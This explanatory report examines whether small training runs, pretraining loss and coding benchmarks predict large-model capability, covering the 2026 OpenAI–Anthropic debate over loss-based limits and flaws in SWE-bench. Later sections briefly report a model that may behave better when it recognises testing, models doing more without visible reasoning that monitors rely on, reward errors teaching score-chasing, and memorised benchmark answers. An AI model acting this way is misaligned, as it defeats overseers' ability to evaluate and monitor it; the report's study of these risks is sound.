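*DataDecide* set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, by a rule based on model size, so all 25 collections had the same settings at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that in companies, a data team recommends a dataset and a training team then tunes the settings for it. The best dataset is therefore the one that performs best when each is trained with its own optimal settings.

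One experiment trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, and another on a version of DCLM with repetitive text removed more strictly. DCLM produced the better model at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, a Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in the loss on validation text, which the model doesn't train on:

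$$\Delta L \approx -\eta a + \frac{\eta^2}{2} b$$

$a$ measures how well the direction that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss, and $b$ measures the curvature, which determines how quickly the benefit runs out as the step gets longer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that dataset A has $a = 1$ and $b = 2{,}000$, while dataset B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1{,}000$.

| Learning rate | Change in loss, A | Change in loss, B | Better dataset |
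|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −0.0000099 | −0.0000080 | A |
| 0.0003 | −0.000210 | −0.000195 | A |
| 0.0005 | −0.000250 | −0.000275 | B |

The order of A and B changes at $\eta = 2(a_A - a_B)/(b_A - b_B) = 0.0004$. At very low rates the squared term is negligible, so $a$ alone determines the order and the order is stable.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a tiny learning rate, between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, instead of a standard rate such as $3 \times 10^{-4}$. These models learn too little to be useful, but the developer only needs to rank them. The one-step argument is only an intuition, because real training takes thousands of steps. However, Wang and colleagues proved that the ranking stabilizes in this way for random-feature models, a much simpler kind of network, if the network is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough.

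To test the method, Wang and colleagues built 23 datasets and tuned the large models separately for each one, over a grid of learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays (weight decay steadily shrinks the parameters during training). When three kinds of small model were trained at standard learning rates, their dataset rankings had correlations below 0.75 with the ranking from tuned 774-million-parameter models. At rates below $10^{-4}$, the correlations rose above 0.92. The ranking from a 125-million-parameter model trained at a tiny rate had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned billion-parameter models. The paper gives this rate as $10^{-5}$ in the text and $10^{-6}$ in a figure caption, but both are within the recommended range.

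They also measured regret, the extra validation loss from missing the best dataset. For a developer who shortlisted only a few datasets using standard learning rates, regret could exceed 0.25. Tiny learning rates reduced it to nearly zero.

Training a model at a tiny learning rate mostly measures how similar a dataset is to the validation text. In the main comparison, that text came from the Pile, a large public collection, and ten of the 23 datasets were variations on it, which may have made some of the comparisons easy. The tiny rate also improved rankings on most of the other tests, including standard benchmarks. But if a developer's validation text doesn't represent what users need, the ranking would be very stable without showing which datasets best meet those needs.

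### Two definitions of the better dataset

The two studies define the target differently, and a proxy can be faithful to one definition and not the other. Suppose that large models trained on two datasets get these benchmark scores:

| Dataset | Same settings for both | Settings tuned for each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 63% |
| B | 60% | 65% |

A small run that favours A is correct under the definition in *DataDecide* but incorrect under the one Wang and colleagues use. The accuracy of small runs therefore depends on how the large model will be trained.

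The two studies also report their main results on different scales, rank correlation and decision accuracy. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 90%, and one of 0.75 to about 78%. So the conventional small runs that Wang and colleagues criticise may have ordered almost as many pairs correctly as the small runs in *DataDecide*. The comparison is rough because one study ranks datasets mainly by validation loss and the other by benchmark accuracy.

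A developer who will use a standard recipe on any data should prefer the fixed-settings target, and one who will tune the recipe should prefer the tuned target. The developer of a very large model is somewhere in between, because they want settings that suit the data but searching for them at full size would take too much compute. They therefore have to estimate the settings from small runs too.

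### Carrying settings to a larger model

The best-known method for carrying settings from a small training run to a large one is maximal update parametrization, or μP. It rescales each layer's learning rate and starting values so that a wider network trains in much the same way as a narrow one. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the original demonstration, in which researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and reused its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

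μP's theory covers changes in width, but settings tuned on a small model can still work poorly when something else changes. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP worked across widths but did badly on an image model with many more layers than the one used for tuning. μP's inventors warned that the settings may not suit a different dataset.

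μP may not work for the reason its inventors gave. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training a language model, and that weight decay keeps training similar across widths after that. If so, a developer who uses μP with the wrong form of weight decay could lose the benefit without knowing why.

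Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, someone who tries four random settings has a 28% chance of at least one good result on the smaller model and a 73% chance on the larger one. Reaching 73% on the smaller model takes 16 tries.

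A comparison of two lightly tuned small models may therefore mostly show which one had luckier settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 settings per model size, they couldn't find a usable scaling law. They found one with 64, and it became accurate with 256. They conclude that others have called small runs unreliable largely because of poor tuning. Their evidence covers changes to the model with the data held fixed, and they expect that choosing between datasets will need other techniques.

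Poor tuning also explains many overstated claims about optimizers, the rules that convert each gradient into a change in the parameters. Papers have reported new optimizers that train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, showed that changing only the learning rate in a common AdamW baseline could double its training speed on a 100-million-parameter model. After tuning every optimizer carefully, they found that the best ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

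The small runs in that study correctly predicted that the new optimizers would be faster in large runs, but the 1.4-fold speedup they showed was too optimistic. The ranking of the new optimizers also depended on the amount of training data. Muon was best in shorter runs, but two others overtook it when models trained on eight or more times the usual amount of text. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same ranking at 124 million and 210 million parameters, but this was an easy test because the larger model was less than twice the size of the smaller one.

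### Carrying over a shortlist

Small runs are often better at ruling out bad options than at finding the best one. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 published changes to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. (The paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline.) At 1.2 billion parameters, only two changes improved benchmark scores by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of tests. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds.

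Every change that finished training at 3 billion parameters still had the same direction of effect, whether helpful or harmful. But the order of the seven helpful changes had a rank correlation of −0.27 with their earlier order. With so few changes and such small differences between them, that is consistent with no relation between the two orders.

Wang and Kanamori tested how many times a model should see a scarce 100-million-token text that makes up 80% of its training data. On a collection of mathematical text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes beat 16 in all twelve paired comparisons and needed half as much training. The gap was about 0.5 nats, too large to be noise.

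On two other collections, they took the number of passes that was best at 80 million parameters and used it at 520 million. The loss was 0.85 nats higher than the best option's on medical text and 2.49 higher on court decisions. Keeping a shortlist of three worked much better. For each number of passes, they measured how far its loss was above the best at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, extended the trend to the larger size, and kept the three with the smallest predicted gaps. These shortlists included the best of the seven options tested on both collections, at both 200 and 520 million parameters. When they simply kept the top three at 80 million, the shortlists left out the best option at 520 million, and the best loss on them was 0.21 and 0.66 nats higher.

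Extrapolation helped here, although it had not in *DataDecide*, probably because the harm from repetition grows steadily with model size, so a straight line can fit the crossings. Unrelated collections of text may not share such a pattern. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) also supports keeping several candidates. It studied how to divide a budget between two kinds of post-training data and found that the range of nearly optimal divisions carried over to larger models more reliably than the single best division.

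### Successive halving

Successive halving uses a shortlist to save training time instead of model size. The developer trains every option briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. It works well when bad options look bad early, and fails when a good option starts slowly. Suppose four options would have these losses if they all trained for eight hours:

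| Option | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.60 | 3.40 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| B | 3.65 | 3.42 | 3.28 | 3.20 |
| C | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.25 | 3.12 |
| D | 3.70 | 3.50 | 3.38 | 3.32 |

After one hour the developer keeps A and B, and after two hours only A. Training A to the end brings the total to 12 hours, compared with 32 for training everything fully. But A finishes at 3.25, while C, which the developer dropped in the first round, would have reached 3.12. A longer second round wouldn't help, because C is no longer being trained by then. If the developer waits four hours before the first cut, they keep C and end up choosing it, but the search takes 24 hours, only a quarter less than training everything fully.

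Late crossings are common partly because most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss often drops quickly as they do. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during this phase, so they advise comparing only finished runs. A developer could instead give every option a short run with its own complete learning-rate schedule. That makes the comparison fairer, but it may select options that are good only in short runs.

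### AI agents that search with short runs

AI agents can now run such searches with little supervision. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that sped up its training. Applying all 20 to a somewhat larger model made its training 11% faster. The larger run was an important check against changes that had only seemed to help by chance, but it tested them together, so some of them may do nothing.

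In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents search for more efficient training programs using ten-minute runs, then trained six of the winning programs and the unmodified starting program for an hour. At 30 minutes, four of the six were ahead of the original program, so a search that kept only the best program at that point would have dropped the original. Those four lost their leads between 42 and 51 minutes. By 60 minutes the original had beaten all six, with a loss of 0.9295 bits per byte against 0.9365 to 0.9765.

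The main cause was the learning-rate schedule, which the agents had tuned for ten-minute runs. In one program the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning. The agents had also been looking for programs that reached a fixed quality with little compute, rather than programs that reached the best quality after an hour.

Many of the underlying ideas did carry over. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries and let it combine and adapt them using one-hour runs. The resulting program reached 0.9112 bits per byte with the same model size, clearly better than the original's 0.9295. This suggests using short runs to find ideas and longer ones to set the schedule.

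An agent may not recheck its earlier findings when it moves to a larger model unless someone tells it to. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned an image model with 5.8 million parameters, then moved to a 22-million-parameter model and a harder dataset. It kept its old settings, although several of them now lowered accuracy, and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. Since the model and the dataset changed together, the case doesn't show which change made those settings harmful. The paper recommends recording the conditions under which each finding was tested, and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change.

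## Does a lower prediction loss mean a more capable model?

In many of the small-run experiments, researchers judged a model by its loss on validation text, so a dataset or optimizer counted as better if it produced a model that predicted that text better. Most people want a model to do more than predict text. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published their companies' loss figures and disagreed about whether the industry should use loss to limit how fast AI advances. Much of the disagreement was about how closely loss tracks what a model can do.

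### From probabilities to a loss

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities $p_i$ that it assigned to the $N$ tokens that did come next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains prediction loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The loss $L$ is then (2.30 + 0.69 + 3.91)/3 = 2.30. Perplexity is $e^L$, which is 10 here, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, and some charts label the loss "log-perplexity".

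Loss is easy to measure because it only requires running the model on text it wasn't trained on, and nobody has to grade an answer. It is also smooth, because it falls a little whenever the model gives the correct token a slightly higher probability. As long as the training recipe stays the same, loss falls predictably as compute increases.

There is also a theoretical argument that a lower loss means a more capable model. A good predictor is a good compressor, because an efficient code uses short descriptions for the tokens a model expects. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that built GPT-4.5 preferred loss to task benchmarks because they reasoned that a model can compress unseen text well only if it has discovered structure in the text.

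However, the loss gives every token equal weight, while success on a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token solution decides whether the answer is right. Raising the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only about 0.002. Slightly better predictions of punctuation could lower it just as much.

### The case for a shared measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's loss history, although it lets competitors see the company's progress more clearly.

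Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Each was tested after pretraining but before any later training, on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

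Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, lists the advantages he sees. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may carry more risk.

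Loss also seems a better proxy than the one lawmakers already use, the amount of computation in a training run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for a frontier model at $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Training methods have improved so quickly that compute is now a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than loss is. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, agrees with OpenAI on this point.

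### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss history in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it: loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, developers could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

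To show the first drawback, Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The method, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it, places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so it can estimate a model's score even if the model took only some of the tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report these figures:

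| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The loss comes from the stage before this training, so it can't reflect its effect. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o1 and o3 but scores lower than both. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

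Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a given loss sets a rough minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

The capability scores also have weaknesses. According to *Epoch AI*, most of the underlying benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores or compare them with the public index. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. That could distort a comparison between the companies, but it can't easily explain a 22-point gap between two OpenAI models.

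The longer history also supports Kaplan. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet progress in capabilities sped up during part of that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to the months when developers began using more reinforcement learning, having models reason before answering, and using more computation per answer. One of its measures, a set of unusual programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work.

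In 2026 the mismatch reversed. METR found that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models began falling several times faster, but their capability scores didn't start improving faster by as much. The same drop in loss has therefore corresponded to different gains in capability at different times.

### How much progress happens at a fixed loss?

A few examples can show that a lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model, but not how much of the overall progress is missing from the loss. Ivanov estimated this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 publicly downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model (the model after pretraining) on text newer than any of the models' training data. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's score on the public capabilities index from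 the base model's loss and the finished model's release date.

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

If that held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would cut the speed of progress by half at most. Ivanov doesn't see this as a flaw in the proposal, since half speed may be a good outcome, but he warns that the result may not hold for closed models or under a cap. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more people and computation into later training, which might then advance faster than it did in his data. Or later training might run out of easy gains without better base models. We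 can't tell from the 19 models which would happen, because none of their developers faced a cap.

Even without reinforcement learning, loss only loosely predicts performance on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, an earlier paper by Lourie and colleagues (2025), reanalysed published data on how task performance changes as models grow. Performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. An index that averages many tasks is usually easier to predict than any one of them, which may be why Ivanov's formula fitted so well.

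Sometimes more pretraining makes the finished model worse. Jacob Springer and colleagues showed this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They argue that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive, so later changes do more damage to what it has learned. A developer who picked the base model with the lower loss could therefore end up with the worse assistant.

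### Comparing losses between companies

OpenAI's losses fall from about 0.9 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.313 to 0.225. Each company measured loss on its own private data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's lower losses therefore don't mean that its models predict text better.

The text matters because some text is easier to predict. Computer code full of standard phrases will give a lower loss than a novel for any model. The units matter because companies divide text into tokens differently (O’Shei, 2026, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*). Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 100-character passage, so that the negative logarithm for the whole passage is 50. The loss is 2.5 per token for a model that splits the passage into 20 tokens and 2.0 for one that splits it into 25, although neither predicted the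 passage better.

Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.5 and removes the problem. A correction of this kind let Ivanov compare models from different developers on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same if they agreed on a text, but it would have to stay out of everyone's training data. That is harder to ensure for a text that several companies share than for one company's private code.

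Comparisons between one company's models can also go wrong. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's results are reassuring on that last point, because the losses he measured on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and the choice between them didn't change his main finding.

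When one company tests its own models on one text, loss can rank them very well. 机器之心 gives both numbers for seven of Anthropic's 2026 models, three of them unreleased:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
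| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss puts 20 of the 21 pairs in the right order, a decision accuracy of 95%. In the one exception, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the August model despite having a higher loss. This is a fairly easy test, because Anthropic was improving its pretraining and later training at the same time, and anything that improved steadily through the year would have ranked the models well. Among the first four OpenAI models, where later training changed much more than pretraining, loss gets two of the six pairs wrong and can't distinguish the models in a third.

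Loss is most reliable for comparing base models from one family on one test set. It is less reliable for comparing finished models, unless their later training was similar.

### What a limit would do to the loss

All of this evidence comes from a period when developers wanted low losses, which are hard to fake without training on the test text. With a limit in force, a developer would want a capable model with a high loss, and it is very easy to raise a loss.

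Ivanov's extreme case is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns that letter zero probability, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. A less obvious version would be enough to get under a limit. Suppose one symbol makes up 1% of the test tokens, and a model with an ordinary loss of 0.761 gives that symbol a probability of one in a million whenever it comes next. Those tokens add 0.138 to the average, raising the loss to about 0.89, close to GPT-4o's.

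Kaplan expects subtler distortions, which needn't involve deliberate cheating. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Each could raise the measured loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. The developer would also lose almost no business, because customers don't pay for a low loss. But a company that wanted to look weak on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors are more likely to catch.

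The third drawback is that he expects developers to respond to a cap on pretraining by training smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, or by moving ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. He thinks this is more dangerous, because Anthropic trains in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in even one environment's reward can teach a model to chase scores.

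As evidence, Kaplan published what he calls preliminary results from an automated audit of four models that entered later training together. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better when observed. The comparison varied the size of the base model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test the small, heavily trained models that worry him.

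OpenAI reasonably worries that lower loss could make models harder to monitor. Its researchers found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out the reasoning that developers rely on to monitor them. Kaplan accepts the finding but argues that the models doing the monitoring will also improve. He thinks a cap on pretraining alone would be riskier. Neither OpenAI nor Kaplan's company has published an experiment that compares the two risks directly.

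Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index is harder to game, but a developer can measure it only after training the model, whereas a limit on loss can take effect earlier. He therefore supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, to leave time for testing. Both companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees, so the evaluators could test unreleased models themselves instead of relying on the loss a company reports.

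## Do benchmark scores predict useful work?

The capability index that Kaplan would track alongside loss is built from benchmark scores, so it can show how useful a model is only if the benchmarks do. Software is a good field to check this in. Most coding benchmarks grade a solution by running automated tests, which takes little effort. But a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, can read the same solution and say whether they would accept it.

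### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of its attempts, the agent's code passed all the tests those developers had written, which the agent had not seen. METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts and judged that none could be added to the project without substantial extra work.

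Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't fully do what the task required. Even if half of all test-passing solutions were good enough to merge, a sample as small as four would contain none about 6% of the time.

The rejected code still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. These estimates are rough, and the people who made them don't maintain the projects.

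METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects and grades each solution with hidden tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers' judgment is therefore noisy too, and METR corrected for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers accept its solutions on 24%, the corrected acceptance rate is 24/68, or 35%, and the gap is 25 points instead of 36. Across the five models, the correction reduced the average gap from 35 points to 24. Even after the correction, maintainers would have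 rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some solutions for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the problem. METR had told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault in 14 of the 15 attempts it had reviewed in 2025. Under normal standards, the gap might have been larger. But each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults.

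METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
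| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For the best model, the tests overstated the horizon about sevenfold. They did better at ranking models, though not very well. The two measures order six of the ten pairs of models the same way and three the opposite way, and the maintainers' horizons are tied for the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both, so choosing by the tests would have led to zero regret. The ranking is uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks and the maintainers' horizons are close together. METR is confident only that the tests overstate the horizons.

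### Tests that check the wrong thing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

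In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, a developer had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the tests checked all three fixes even though the problem description included only one of the bugs.

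OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found hard, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. It does mean that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed. If no honest solution could pass any of those, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models were already scoring close to that.

METR found far fewer valid solutions among those the tests rejected. Its maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one. Neither sample was random, and METR's came from three projects and mostly from older models, whose failures are more often due to code that doesn't work. The two results are still hard to reconcile fully, and a random sample of failed solutions would help.

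OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later (on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

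The best models had scored 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the sound tasks were worth only 70 points. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. The human reviewers considered this the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models can also pass by copying solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models did this.

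Overly strict tests lower a score and lenient ones raise it, so a benchmark with both faults can still produce a plausible total. Both faults matter more as models improve. When models solve 20% of tasks, most failures are the models' own, but when they solve 80%, a large share of the failures may come from bad tests.

### Answers the model has already seen

Even a perfect test gives a misleading score if the model learned the answers in training. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to avoid when both the benchmark and the training text come from the public internet.

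One early way to measure how much memorization raises benchmark scores was to write a new version of an old test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 problems that matches the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Accuracy tended to fall more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that partial memorization caused some of the difference. But even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

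The GSM1k results matter for ranking because scores dropped more for some models than for others, so a contaminated model could rank above a slightly better one. Contamination that raised every score equally would not change the ranking.

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested directly for memorization in three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It had GPT-5 question each model about each problem for 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's details when given only its identification code.

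This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points they gained from it. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. On one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had a parameter the hidden tests required. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, so 6.2 points does not measure how much the scores were inflated.

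Newer models also memorize. When the security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the project's real fix (*Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*). The model scored 64.8% on whether its code worked but only 36.9% on security, so its score depended heavily on what the test covered.

### Scores chosen for publication

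A developer can also inflate a score by measuring many times and publishing the best result, even when the test and the model's training have no faults. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

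The gain from picking the top-scoring version can be pure luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer would look about 20 points better than it is. New votes after the release would gradually remove that error, but not an advantage that came from choosing the version whose style voters liked most, because new voters would probably like the style too.

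Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received under 30% combined. In one experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test made from similar prompts. A company with more data can therefore climb the ranking partly by learning what this site's visitors ask and like.

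Selective reporting can be less deliberate. METR used scores from Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified and notes that they tended to be lower than the scores developers published. METR guesses that Epoch's software was less tuned for high scores. Readers who compare a company's own score for its model with an outsider's score for a rival model may be seeing a difference in tuning.

### Grading on whether a maintainer would merge

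One response to these problems is to write better grading criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They turned their standards into a list of criteria, some of which are blockers, meaning they would not merge a solution that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

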